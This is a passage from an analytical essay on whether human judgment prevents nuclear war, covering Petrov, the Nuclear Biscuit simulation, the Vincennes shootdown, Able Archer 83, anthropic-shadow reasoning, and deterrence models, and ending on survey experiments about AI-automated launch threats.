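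Rules cannot cover faults that nobody has imagined, such as the false alarm caused by the moon in 1960. A checklist could include Podvig's missing option, but an officer would need to know how the equipment normally behaved to judge when to choose it. Petrov had helped to install his system and had written its emergency protocol, an advantage that few duty officers can have had.

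## When people comply or misjudge

Few people who might have to act on a nuclear warning know the equipment as well as Petrov did. An American president probably knows it least and practices least. In *15 minutes to save the world* (2021), the Guardian journalist Julian Borger reports that Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University, and Moritz Kütt, of the Institute for Peace Research and Security Policy in Hamburg, found no evidence of any president except Carter taking part in a realistic drill. Weiner and Kütt built a virtual-reality simulation that puts volunteers in the president's role, and most of the volunteers launched nuclear weapons.

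### Inside the simulation

The simulation is called the Nuclear Biscuit, after the card that carries the president's launch codes. Borger, who tried it in Washington, began in a virtual Oval Office. A siren sounded, and a military aide took him to an underground room. A voice told him that sensors had detected 299 missiles launched from Russia, thought "with high confidence" to be heading for the United States and most likely for its ICBM silos. About two million Americans would die. A clock showed 12 minutes and 44 seconds, and a general warned that the country would lose all its ICBMs if Borger did not decide before it reached zero.

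The siren was still going, and it took Borger a few minutes to remember that a president could have it turned off. His national security adviser was stuck in traffic. The aide then laid out three options:

- a limited strike on Russian ICBM silos and the main submarine and bomber bases, killing 5 to 15 million people;
- a full-scale strike on Russia's nuclear forces, killing 10 to 25 million;
- a strike that also hit the Russian leadership and the industries that sustain a war, killing 30 to 45 million.

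The three options on the page did not include holding fire, though a participant could still choose it. Borger asked whether the warning might come from a cyberattack and learned that nobody could be sure. He rejected all three options and ordered retaliation only if missiles landed and the attack proved real, which was in effect a second strike. Kütt told him that the great majority of participants had picked an option from the page and that "only very few decided not to respond."

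Weiner and Kütt collected their data from Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington between September and December 2021, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, which helped design the project. In a seminar summary published by the program, they describe one experiment and two controlled observations but don't say what they varied in the experiment. They conclude that the results cast doubt on whether any president facing an incoming strike would decide as rationally as American policy assumes.

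The exact share who launched is uncertain. *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, Riles's notes to an interview with Weiner, puts it at two-thirds. A figure of 90 percent of 79 participants also circulates, but the description of the data that Weiner and Kütt (2025) deposited as *Nuclear Biscuit* gives neither number. The two percentages might cover different groups, or the counts might have treated an order like Borger's differently. The deposit consists of transcripts of what participants did and said afterwards, due for release in December 2025, and counting the launches in them should settle the question. Until someone publishes that count, "about two-thirds" is the safer figure.

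Global Zero, which announced the simulation's debut in *At Munich Security Conference, World Leaders Experience Nuclear Crisis in VR*, campaigns against nuclear weapons and helped pay for the project. It therefore has an interest in a frightening result, and the siren, the absent adviser and the insistent general all push the participant toward launching. But these details are plausible. Weiner and Kütt interviewed former officials when they designed the scenario, and key people also failed to get on the line in the real drills of 1977.

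### Whether "do not launch" is on the page

The three-option page has a real counterpart, with the president's choices reduced to what Common Dreams calls a "one-page, cartoon-like menu". One of Bill Clinton's aides compared it to a Denny's breakfast menu. A president can always decline to launch, but advisers might not list that option.

In a survey experiment described in Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible*, Weiner had some people choose only between strikes with different death tolls, while others also saw an explicit option not to launch. More people chose not to launch when that option was listed. Many of them would apparently have otherwise picked the strike with the fewest deaths. Weiner infers that these people never wanted to launch but lacked the presence of mind to ask for an option that wasn't listed.

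That may be right, but part of the effect could come from the survey format. Someone answering an online survey expects to have to choose one of the options, and if every option is a nuclear strike, the smallest strike is the closest to a refusal. A president can object to the options. The simulation is better evidence here because its participants could object too, and mostly didn't. The size of the effect is unclear because neither Scientific American nor *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, by Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente, gives percentages. The latter recommends printing "do not launch" and "pause and verify" on the same page as the strikes and in the same format. This would be easy to do, so it is a good idea even if the effect is small. It resembles Podvig's suggestion that the warning officers of 1980 needed an option for distrusting the display.

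A larger study shows that adding a strike option can change people's choices even when restraint is always available. In *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,957 American adults online about an imaginary war with Iran that the United States was going to win. Participants could continue the ground war, losing a number of American troops that varied between groups, or end it sooner by destroying an Iranian city with a nuclear weapon. Half were offered a strike that would kill 100,000 civilians, and half were offered one that would kill two million. Later, everyone chose again with both strikes and the ground war as options.

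| Strike offered at first | Chose it at first | Chose the 100,000-death strike from the full list | Chose the 2-million-death strike from the full list | Total choosing a strike from the full list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 deaths | 31.6% | 28.2% | 4.0% | 32.2% |
| 2 million deaths | 27.6% | 34.9% | 5.1% | 40.0% |

Adding a worse nuclear strike to the options barely changed total support for using nuclear weapons, but adding a smaller one raised it by more than 12 percentage points. The increase came from 169 people who had preferred the ground war to killing two million people but decided that killing 100,000 was acceptable, which one of them called "kind of like a bargain."

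Some of the same researchers have described the result too loosely. In *The Risk of Relying on Cooler Heads to Prevail in Nuclear War*, Post, Slovic and McDermott attribute it to the decoy effect, in which a bad option makes another look good, and stress that 37.4 percent of respondents changed their preference once the smaller strike was available. But *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* explicitly says that this shift was not a decoy effect. Most of the respondents who changed, 259 people, had already chosen the larger nuclear strike and switched to the smaller, less destructive one.

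Support for the 100,000-death strike also rose with the expected American losses, from about one in seven when the scenario mentioned no troop losses to one in two when it predicted 40,000. Even so, about 70 percent of all choices were for continuing the ground war, which did not involve nuclear weapons.

### How hypothetical choices differ from duty

Nobody in these studies was responsible for a real decision. Survey respondents get a modest payment whatever they answer, and a volunteer in a headset may launch out of curiosity to see what happens. Weiner thinks some participants picked an option just to end the experience. A real president would presumably also want the crisis to be over, but could not end it by launching.

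Duty could push people either way. A president who believed that millions would die might hesitate far longer than a student in goggles, or might be too frightened or angry to look for another option. Post, Slovic and McDermott found some evidence about anger when they asked civilians and military personnel to imagine a serious military escalation against the United States. In the military sample, 89 percent expected to feel high levels of anger and only 29 percent high levels of fear. Earlier research associates anger with taking risks and fear with avoiding them. They add that expertise does not protect people from such distortions. This is plausible, but predicting one's anger on a questionnaire is very different from acting on it in a command post.

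The Iran scenario is also a poor match for a false alarm. It is about deliberately starting a nuclear war, with the facts known and no missiles on the way, whereas Petrov and the NORAD officers had to decide whether the warnings they received were real.

Research on the subject is thin. Kause, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons*, searched for post-Cold War studies of how people respond to nuclear weapons and found 256 that met their criteria. They saw only some evidence that the field was moving beyond "occasional, scattered, one-off studies". Their review mainly covered the public rather than the people who staff warning centres.

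### Major Hering's question

Unlike survey respondents, the people who turn the launch keys have been selected for the job. In late 1973 Major Harold Hering, who had flown rescue helicopters in Vietnam, was training for a Minuteman crew at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. He asked how he could know that an order to launch his missiles was lawful, or, in the version usually quoted, that it "came from a sane president".

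The Air Force took Hering off the course. It held that a launch officer did not need to know whether the order was lawful. Hering replied that he did, "because I am a human being". In 1975 a board of inquiry recommended his discharge for "failure to demonstrate acceptable qualities of leadership", and his career ended.

The Air Force removed Hering for asking what checks there were on the person giving a launch order, not for refusing one. Its case was reasonable, since a crew in an underground capsule can check that an order's codes are valid but can't judge a president's reasons in the few minutes available. But a service that removes officers for asking such questions will end up with crews who don't have them or don't voice them.

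The launch system was also designed not to depend on any single crew. Five crews shared control of a squadron of 50 Minuteman missiles, and two crews were enough to launch all 50, even if the other three refused.

One officer's dismissal does not show how many other officers would have obeyed. The best evidence that some might not have is that Soviet missile centres ignored a mistaken alert order in the mid-1970s, although their officers had presumably been trained to comply too. But a crew would have much less reason to doubt a correctly coded launch order during a crisis.

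### The *Vincennes*

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. Although no nuclear weapons were involved, the crew, like the staff of a warning centre, had minutes to decide whether a contact on a screen was an attack. The ship's Aegis air-defence system, the Navy's most advanced, produced correct data.

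The airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iranian fighters also used, while the *Vincennes* was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats. One operator reported a type of transponder signal associated with military aircraft, and the crew labelled the contact an F-14 fighter. The official investigators, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, thought the operator's equipment was probably still set to the airfield and had picked up a military plane there.

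Men in the control room then told Captain Will Rogers that the aircraft was descending and speeding up as it came toward the ship. The ship's recordings showed an airliner climbing steadily inside a commercial air corridor and transmitting a civilian code. The airliner did not answer radio warnings, most of which went out on a military frequency it could not receive. An officer called out that it might be a commercial flight, and Rogers acknowledged this but was not persuaded. The inquiry estimated that Rogers decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after he first heard of a possible threat.

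Fogarty's report suggested that "stress, task fixation, and unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major role. It said the operators had expected an F-14 and unconsciously made the evidence fit, which it called "scenario fulfillment." The inquiry found that Rogers had acted reasonably on what his crew told him, recommended no action against him, and held Iran partly responsible for letting an airliner fly near a battle.

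The crew had reason to expect an attack. Fourteen months earlier, Iraqi missiles had hit another American ship in the Gulf, the *Stark*, and killed 37 sailors. In Bayesian terms, the crew's prior odds were high, so a fairly weak signal was enough to convince them. But bad luck doesn't fully explain their error, because they also misreported the altitude, the evidence that should have corrected them.

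The chain of command did not catch the mistake either. Rogers told his superior by radio that he intended to fire on an F-14, and the superior agreed, provided that the ship warned the aircraft first. The superior had only the *Vincennes*'s account to go on. Later that day the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff told reporters that the plane had been descending. The captain of a nearby frigate, the *Sides*, was tracking the same aircraft and judged it no threat, but his opinion did not reach Rogers in time.

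Better sensors would have helped Petrov, whose computer gave a false warning that he doubted. They did not help Rogers, the captain of the *Vincennes*, because his crew misread correct information from the ship's computer.

### Presidents, launch crews and analysts

Someone who trusts the judgment of warning officers can reply that most of this evidence concerns other people. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* examines the sole authority of the president, who decides how to respond to an attack that others have already assessed. Launch crews check that an order is authentic and carry it out. Warning analysts decide whether there is an attack, and doubting the display is part of their job. The simulation gave volunteers no sensor readings to interpret, so those who launched after hearing "high confidence" did not misread any. Hering's dismissal is also weak evidence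 of what NORAD wanted from the officers at its screens.

This reply answers the examples of the Biscuit and Hering, but not that of the *Vincennes*, whose operators were doing an analyst's work. The main difference is that they were in a battle, while the American alarms of 1979 and 1980 came on fairly ordinary days. The *Vincennes* may therefore be a better guide than NORAD to how warning officers would perform in a crisis, when a false alarm would be most dangerous.

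The separate jobs also happen in sequence. If analysts wrongly report high confidence, the president is the last person able to stop a launch, and the simulation suggests that many people in that position would not stop it. The analysts' accuracy therefore matters more when the president is less likely to show restraint.

The researchers who are most worried about individual judgment still rely on the restraint of other people. In May 2026, during the war in Iran, Slovic and McDermott argued in *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'* that the president had psychological traits that made nuclear use more likely. They looked to legislators and to military and civilian leaders to prevent it.

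### A test of real warning crews

Armed forces could measure whether trained warning officers can reliably reject a false alarm. They would test serving crews, on their normal shifts, on a simulator that copies their real displays and telephone lines but has no connection to the live system, to avoid repeating the false alarm of November 1979. Some sessions would simulate a real attack and others a fault. The faults should include convincing ones, such as a complete and realistic raid, as well as obvious nonsense like that of June 1980.

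The organizers would randomly vary the confidence level the computer displayed, whether intelligence reports described a crisis, whether other posts saw the same thing, and whether the checklist let an officer reject the display. They would record each crew's verdict, how long it took and which sources the officers consulted. Some scenarios have to be real attacks, because a crew that called everything false would otherwise get a perfect score, as the best strategy did in LessWrong's 2024 game.

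Measuring how often crews wrongly confirm an attack would take many sessions. If crews got through 300 independent false alarms without confirming an attack, their true error rate could still be as high as about one in a hundred, by the usual statistical rule (three divided by the number of trials). Crews would also know that they were in a simulator, so their fear would not be real. The organizers could reduce that problem by running sessions without notice and including long stretches when nothing happens, but they could not remove it without making officers believe that a nuclear attack was happening, which no government should try.

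If officers often confirmed false alarms as real in the crisis sessions, that would be strong evidence against relying on them, because they would have failed even without the fear of a real crisis. A low rate of such errors would be weaker evidence in their favour, and would apply only to crews with similar training and equipment.

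## What would have happened otherwise, and which cases we never see

The claim that an officer prevented a nuclear war is a close-call counterfactual, a claim that a small change would have produced a very different outcome. Nobody can test it directly because the events never happened, but we can list what else would have had to go wrong and ask how likely each of those things was.

### Counting the steps

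To estimate the risk of war without Petrov's refusal, an analyst can start by specifying what would have replaced it. He might have confirmed the attack or said nothing, or another officer might have had his shift. The analyst then lists each step from that change to nuclear war and estimates the probability of each, assuming all the earlier steps have happened. Multiplying these estimates gives the chance that this particular chain would have ended in war.

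Invented numbers show how much the answer can vary. Someone who thinks that each of four steps was 90 percent likely gets:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.66

Someone more doubtful might get:

0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.0045

These two people could agree on every documented fact and still give estimates that differ by a factor of nearly 150. Even the first, who finds every step close to certain, has to accept about one chance in three that no war would have followed. Even if the second person's estimate of 0.45 percent is right, an officer's refusal can matter enormously, though it probably didn't prevent a war. If the war would have killed a billion people, a 0.45 percent chance of it is equivalent, on average, to 4.5 million deaths.

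Analysts have used the same method to estimate the risk of future wars. *Less Hollywood, more car crash*, a post from the Cambridge research centre CRASSH, describes nuclear crises as a tree in which each stage has only a low probability of leading to a worse one. It cites a 2008 estimate by Martin Hellman that the yearly chance of a nuclear war growing out of a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis was between 0.02 and 0.5 percent. Over sixty years, the chance of such a war would be between about 1 and 26 percent.

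Some scholars of luck reject this kind of arithmetic. Kalanyos (2025), in *What Luck Has to Do With It*, defines nuclear luck as what remains when risk management has missed a danger and outside factors happen to stop it from escalating. Kalanyos argues that luck in this sense cannot be calculated, and faults an earlier writer for trying. This is a good reason to distrust any single figure, but a weaker objection to listing the steps, because the list also shows where evidence is lacking.

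### B-59 and Petrov, step by step

The guesses in this table are not measurements. They mark out a range that a reasonable person could defend.

| Step, if Arkhipov had not intervened | Reason to think it likely | Reason to doubt it | Low guess | High guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savitsky sticks to his order | He probably gave it at least once | Orlov remembered him calming himself | 0.2 | 0.6 |
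| The crew fires the nuclear torpedo | Leonenko said they readied it | A special officer guarded it, and Moscow had not authorized its use | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| The Americans reply with nuclear weapons | They could hardly have ignored a nuclear explosion among their ships | Kennedy did not retaliate when a Soviet missile shot down an American U-2 that same day | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| The fighting becomes a general nuclear war | Both sides had forces on high alert | Both leaders were looking for a way out | 0.3 | 0.8 |

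The low guesses multiply to less than half a percent and the high ones to 30 percent. The testimony about B-59 is evidence about the first two steps. The guesses for the other two rest only on general reasoning about how Kennedy and Khrushchev would have responded to an unprecedented event, so opening the Russian archives would narrow the range less than one might hope.

If Petrov had confirmed the attack, the command centres above him would still have had to believe him, and the leadership would have had to assemble within minutes. Both are plausible. A general war would have been close to certain if the Soviet Union had then fired. The main uncertainty is whether the leaders would have ordered a launch before the radars could show that no missiles were coming. That was almost impossible on Podvig's account of Soviet launch posture, but quite likely on Blair's. Someone who gives Blair's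 account a 10 percent chance of being right, and thinks the leaders would have fired only half the time even then, cannot put the overall chance of war above 5 percent.

A refusal may also have mattered more than who made it. If most officers in Petrov's position would have doubted a warning of five missiles, another officer on duty that night would probably have doubted it too. Arkhipov looks harder to replace, since he happened to sail on B-59 rather than one of the other three submarines.

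### How experts judge close calls

Few experts reach their views on close calls by working through such a list. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow tested professional observers of world politics in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (2001). Experts who explained history by general laws, such as the law that nuclear deterrence keeps the peace, tended to reject scenarios in which the Cold War nearly became open war, especially if they disliked leaving questions open. An expert could resist a scenario by denying that its initial small change was possible, that the change would have had the claimed effect, or that the effect would have lasted.

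Tetlock and Lebow also asked experts to look back at the Cuban missile crisis and estimate, day by day, how likely a peaceful ending had been and how likely a more violent one. Some experts judged all the violent endings together, while others first broke them down into kinds, such as fighting confined to the Caribbean or spreading beyond it, and conventional or nuclear fighting. Those who broke them down rated violence as more likely, so much so that their probabilities for all the possible endings added up to more than one. Open-minded experts were the most prone to this error.

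So imagining what might have happened can mislead as badly as dogma. Splitting one path to war into many steps usually makes it look less likely, while imagining many separate paths makes war look more likely. The table for B-59 follows a single path. Savitsky also had conventional torpedoes, and sinking a destroyer with one could have led to a wider war without the submarine firing a nuclear weapon. A fair estimate would include that path too, which would raise the total by an unknown amount.

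### The missing cases

Even a perfect analysis of B-59 and Petrov would reveal little about false alarms in general, because these cases are not a random sample. Four factors determine which cases people hear about, and they bias the sample in different directions.

Cases in which one brave person changed the outcome are more likely to attract films and prizes, so they will make up nearly all of any list compiled from those sources.

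Popular accounts leave out most of the routine corrections, in which officers looked at a signal and sorted it out. Hart and Goldwater counted 3,703 routine conferences and 147 on possible threats in the eighteen months to June 1980, and these accounts describe almost none of them. They focus on two of the four threat assessment conferences, those of November 1979 and June 1980. They rarely mention the one in March 1980, the only one of the four that concerned missiles in flight.

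Those figures are incomplete. Before June 1980, NORAD kept no records of the false messages that its own computers and communications equipment produced, so it estimated from memory that there were two or three a year. If officers caught most of those errors easily, the missing records make good judgment look rarer and more heroic than it was. They also hide the system's failures if some errors went unnoticed for a long time.

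Secrecy hides cases that would embarrass a government. It also makes the Americans look unusually accident-prone, because their archives are the most open. Governments can even withdraw material that historians already have. In 2021 the State Department published a 15-page appendix about a nuclear scare in November 1983 as part of its official history of American foreign policy. The National Security Archive reported in November 2025 that the department had deleted the appendix without public notice. The department cited court rulings that had let the government withhold an original copy of one of the documents. Readers can still find the text only because others had saved it.

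The last distortion is survivorship bias, because few historians would have survived a nuclear war to study how it began. Pelopidas describes a related "survivability bias," in which scholars reason about nuclear weapons as though survival were the normal outcome, because they all write from a world that survived.

The record includes people who wrongly believed a warning and did no lasting harm. A radar crew mistook a test tape for an attack in October 1962, and staff at a Soviet missile centre obeyed a mistaken alert order. Such people are better evidence of how often judgment fails than those who refused to act on false alarms, but writers have written much less about them.

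### What a record without a war can prove

The rule for testing warning crews, three divided by the number of trials, also gives a rough upper limit on the risk of war per alarm. For the exact limit, suppose that each alarm carries the same chance p of causing a war and that the alarms are independent. The chance of getting through n of them is then (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

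p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 10 alarms the bound is 26 percent. For the 147 conferences on possible threats it is 2 percent.

At the upper bound of 2 percent per alarm, 147 alarms would have had a 95 percent chance of causing a nuclear war within eighteen months. This follows from how the bound is defined, since it excludes only risks so high that peace would have had less than a 5 percent chance. Counting smaller events, by using all 3,703 routine conferences, lowers the bound to 0.08 percent per conference, but the bound for the eighteen months as a whole is still 95 percent.

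Even this weak conclusion assumes that the alarms were independent, and they were not. One faulty circuit caused the alarms of both 3 June and 6 June 1980, and by the second the officers knew what to suspect. The underlying rate was also changing, with 78 conferences on possible threats in all of 1979 and 69 in the first half of 1980. More seriously, none of the 147 conferences took place during a crisis like the one in 1962. If the danger is that frightened officers will believe a false warning, these conferences hardly tested it, and the useful value of n may be close to zero.

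Selection also weakens the bound. A writer who lists ten famous alarms that ended well has chosen them partly because they ended well, so the list would look the same whether the risk was small or large. Senators Hart and Goldwater did much better by counting every conference in a fixed period. But even their count is subject to selection, because a nuclear war in 1979 would probably have prevented them from publishing their report in October 1980.

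### The anthropic shadow

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that this problem affects every estimate of catastrophic risk from the historical record. The paper is mainly about natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes. People can't find in their own past a disaster that would have prevented them from existing. The paper calls this blind spot a shadow and concludes that it makes the worst disasters look rarer than they are.

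Their simplest model has one possible catastrophe with probability P, which humanity survives with probability Q. Among the histories that still contain people, the share that include the catastrophe is:

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

If P is 0.5 and Q is 0.1, this comes to 0.05 / 0.55, or one in eleven. The true chance is one in two, so survivors who relied on what they saw would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. As Q approaches zero, the error grows without limit. The paper infers that history gives no grounds for confidence about any event that would certainly have killed everyone.

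Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the figure of 5.5 but denies that it shows what survivors should believe. The figure describes what people would probably see if they already knew that the risk was one in two. Real survivors have to infer the risk from what they see, including their own survival.

Another invented example shows the difference. Suppose two kinds of planet are equally common. The chance of a supervolcanic eruption in each period is one in eleven on calm planets and one in two on violent planets. Life survives one eruption in ten on both. The inhabitants of one planet have lived through eleven periods and find traces of one eruption.

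- Life lasts eleven periods on about 39 percent of calm planets and 0.14 percent of violent ones, so survival favours a calm planet by about 280 to 1.
- Among planets where life has survived, exactly one eruption is more typical of the violent kind, by nearly 4 to 1.
- Taken together, the evidence favours a calm planet by about 72 to 1.

The inhabitants should therefore conclude that eruptions are about as rare as they look. Ćirković and colleagues noticed a reason to think the planet is violent, but Thomas thinks they neglected a much stronger reason to think it isn't. He proves more generally that the two effects cancel when the record is long.

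Thomas also imagines an observer on Mars, safe from any eruption on Earth, who studies the Earth's history and estimates the risk in the ordinary way. The survivors on Earth have the same evidence, so it is hard to see why they should reach a different answer merely because they could have died. *Against Anthropic Shadow* also finds that the simple estimate is "probably ok after all", although its author worries about having missed something because so many clever people accept the original argument.

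Thomas has the better case. Even if the opposing argument were right, it would apply only weakly to nuclear war, because many people would have survived to write about it. *Anthropic Arguments and MAD* points out that the distortion can be no larger than the ratio of today's population to the population after such a war, which is two if half as many people would now be alive. A contributor to *Nuclear war anthropics* argues further that if there had been many real near misses, people should by now expect to find themselves living after a nuclear war. They find themselves in a world that hasn't had one, which is some evidence that the risks were lower.

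The strength of that evidence depends on what one believed before. In *Datasets that change the odds you exist*, the blogger Dynomight (2024) imagines someone in October 1962 who puts the yearly risk of nuclear war at 1 percent. After sixty-two years without one, a person who had been very unsure of that estimate should lower it to about 0.64 percent, while a person who had been almost certain should lower it only to 0.99 percent. Neither result depends on whether the observer could have died.

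The absence of nuclear war is also evidence against the most dramatic claims taken together. If each of ten past alarms had an even chance of ending in war, the chance of avoiding war every time was about one in a thousand. It is far more likely that the estimates are too high. But this record reflects the risk with people in place to catch errors. No country has run its forces without them, so we can't tell from it what the risk would have been otherwise. The refusals could therefore have been essential even if every alarm carried little danger.

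### General Perroots and Able Archer 83

The deleted appendix concerned a case in which luck seems to have played a larger part than in Petrov's. In November 1983, about six weeks after the satellite alarm, NATO held Able Archer 83, a yearly exercise in which headquarters practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Leonard Perroots, an American general then in charge of intelligence for the US Air Forces in Europe, described what had happened in *End of Tour Report Addendum* (Perroots, 1989), a memo he wrote as he retired.

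On the morning of 5 November, Perroots read an intercept report from the National Security Agency. Soviet fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany had been on heightened alert since the evening of 2 November, with orders to arm one squadron in each regiment and keep it ready to take off within thirty minutes. If the order applied everywhere, it covered at least 108 aircraft. One squadron had run into an unexpected balance problem and asked to leave off a jamming pod. His analysts took this as a sign that its crews were loading real weapons in a combination they had never carried before.

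Perroots told his commander, General Billy Minter, that the activity was probably a reaction to the exercise. Minter asked whether to raise the alert level of the real American forces. Perroots answered that they should watch carefully but did not have enough evidence to justify raising it. He declined to recommend a precaution. There was no false report of missiles, and nobody had proposed using a weapon.

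A more disturbing report arrived on 2 December, after the exercise ended. The Soviet 4th Air Army, based in Poland, had also gone on alert, and its measures "included preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons." The source was too sensitive for the information to be distributed quickly. Perroots wrote that he was "uncertain what advice" he would have given if he had known at the time what he learned later.

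People still disagree about how dangerous this was. According to the National Security Archive, the president's intelligence advisory board interviewed more than 75 people and concluded in 1990 that the United States might have put relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger". Two senior CIA officials, replying to Perroots, called the episode worrisome and said that another officer in his position might have recommended an alert with serious consequences.

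Fritz Ermarth, who wrote the CIA's early reports on the scare, disagrees. He says in The Week's *Newly declassified documents reveal how America missed a major nuclear war scare* that hindsight makes it easy to second-guess the agency, and that saying the world moved closer to war far overstates the case. CIA analysts admitted in another study that they did not know how real the fear was or how far parts of the Soviet security apparatus had used it for their own ends. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London secretly working for Britain, reported that Moscow feared a surprise attack, but he knew nothing of the military alert. He suspected that the panic might be a political ploy.

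The alert is well supported. Besides the two intercept reports, photographs from about 9 November showed fully armed fighters at a base in East Germany. But one would expect a country to keep armed aircraft waiting whether it was about to strike or afraid of being struck, so Ermarth is right not to infer Soviet leaders' intentions from the alert.

He is less convincing if he means that nothing could have gone wrong. Gordievsky said that analysts in Moscow expected a Western attack to begin from a NATO alert stage called State Orange, which the exercise was simulating at the time. Real American aircraft preparing for combat would have fitted that expectation. Radar would have shown within minutes that Petrov's missiles did not exist, but no sensor could have shown that real American preparations were not the start of an attack. Soviet leaders would still have had to choose to start a war,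 and the documents contain no evidence that they were close to doing so.

One way to separate luck from judgment is to ask what the person would have done with better information. More information would have supported Petrov's decision, since the radars detected nothing. Arkhipov, in Ketov's account, persuaded Savitsky by noticing a signal the captain had missed. Perroots might have given worse advice had he known more. His reasoning was sound given the evidence he had, but the good outcome may have depended on a report reaching him four weeks late.

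The National Security Archive quotes the advisory board as praising the officers for acting correctly "out of instinct, not informed guidance", and Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *That Time an Airman Accidentally Prevented a Nuclear Apocalypse* reports that the board described the recommendation as "made in ignorance". To leave less to chance, Perroots suggested moving the exercise away from the Soviet holiday on 7 November, because a grounding of Soviet aircraft for the holiday looked just like a grounding for an alert. He also arranged for the most sensitive intercepts to reach the American warning centre in Germany. This was sensible, but it meant that the next officer in his position would see the more alarming picture while there was still time to act on it.

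## What a possible human refusal costs deterrence

Petrov, Perroots and the American duty officers all held back when no attack was coming. The main strategic objection to relying on human refusals is that the same readiness to doubt could delay or prevent retaliation in a real attack, and an enemy who expected that might be more willing to attack.

### The credibility objection

Nuclear deterrence depends on how a potential attacker expects the other country to respond. Even a country with thousands of missiles is less able to deter an attack if the attacker thinks its president will freeze, or its officers will dismiss the warning or refuse to kill millions of people in a war already lost. Planners who want to leave presidents and officers less discretion may, like Petrov, be trying to prevent a war.

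The objection is strongest where retaliation would be hardest to justify at the time. The French president Charles de Gaulle doubted that the United States would "trade New York for Paris", as Schwartz and Horowitz recall. If Paris were destroyed, retaliating would not bring it back and might lead to the destruction of New York too. A president with time to think might refuse for good reasons, and Soviet leaders could have foreseen that.

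Refusals are part of a wider problem that *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) calls the "always-never dilemma". Nuclear forces must always be ready to launch on a valid order, but must never launch by accident or without authority. Scott Sagan thinks meeting both demands is effectively impossible. Making refusal harder helps ensure that valid orders are carried out, but it usually makes accidental or unauthorized launches harder to prevent.

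### A small model

Let r be the chance that the person in charge refuses to retaliate in a real attack, and f the chance that the same person refuses in a false alarm. An attacker expects to gain G from attacking and to lose C if the other side retaliates. The threat deters the attacker if:

(1 − r)C > G

Suppose C is 100 and G is 50. Deterrence then holds as long as r is below 0.5. The table compares four invented decision-makers.

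| Who decides | r | f | Attacker's expected loss | Does the threat deter? | Mistaken launches prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A machine that always fires | 0 | 0 | 100 | Yes | None |
| A very reluctant person | 0.9 | 0.9 | 10 | No | 90% |
| A mildly reluctant person | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60 | Yes | 40% |
| A person who can tell the cases apart | 0.2 | 0.9 | 80 | Yes | 90% |

Someone who refuses equally often in false alarms and real attacks cannot prevent half of the mistaken launches without also losing deterrence. The valuable person can tell the two apart, which requires good evidence as well as a conscience.

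The machine deters no better than the discriminating person here, since an expected loss of 80 already deters an attacker who hopes to gain 50. If the hoped-for gain, G, rises to 90, only the machine deters. The objection is therefore strongest when the attacker's stakes are very high or when retaliation is already doubtful, as in de Gaulle's example. It is much weaker when the attacker would lose its own cities for a modest gain.

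The attacker acts on an estimate of r, and the famous refusals are poor evidence about r. An enemy who reads about Petrov learns that an officer doubted a false alarm, which is evidence about f, but learns little about what he would have done if radar had confirmed an attack.

The model also suggests that discretion is more useful for warning officers than for launch crews. Two of a Minuteman squadron's five crews were enough to launch its missiles. If each crew independently refused a real order one time in five, at least two would still comply more than 99 percent of the time. But launch crews can check only an order's codes, so they have little basis for telling a mistaken order from a justified one. Warning officers are better placed to judge because they can compare sensors. A government that wants a low r and a high f therefore has good reason to limit the crews' discretion while protecting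 the warning officers' freedom to say that a display is wrong.

### Does automation make a threat more credible?

The most extreme answer to the objection is to let a computer launch the weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz explain its appeal with the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the car can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to swerve to avoid a crash. Leaders can also make their threats more believable by giving launch authority to junior officers or putting missiles on high alert, but a person still has to choose to launch. A computer will carry out a suicidal threat unless it is programmed not to.

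Schwartz and Horowitz tested this argument in three survey experiments in Britain, first reported in *Out of the Loop* (2025) and then in the final version, *Delegating Destruction* (2026). Respondents read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that Vladimir Putin had threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries at the first sign of NATO using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there.

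In one version, Putin kept control of the decision, while in the other, artificial intelligence (AI) would launch automatically if Russian early-warning systems detected NATO's missiles or aircraft. Both versions said that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order. The first experiment also stated whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision. The other two experiments left this out because a real system might include an override, which made them a harder test of automation.

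| Sample | Would Russia fire if NATO crossed the line? | Support for crossing the line | Would Russia fire by accident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12.3 points likelier with automation | Lower with automation | 13 points likelier |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Likelier with automation | No clear difference | Likelier |
| 117 members of Parliament (MPs), October 2024 | About 39% in both versions | 9 points lower with automation | No clear difference |

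In the first experiment, 20 percent of respondents who read about the automated threat strongly opposed crossing Putin's line, compared with 10.9 percent of those who read the other version. The automated threat did not make respondents see Russia as more threatening, or increase their support for military spending or for keeping British nuclear weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz think any explicit nuclear threat, automated or not, pushes those opinions close to their limits.

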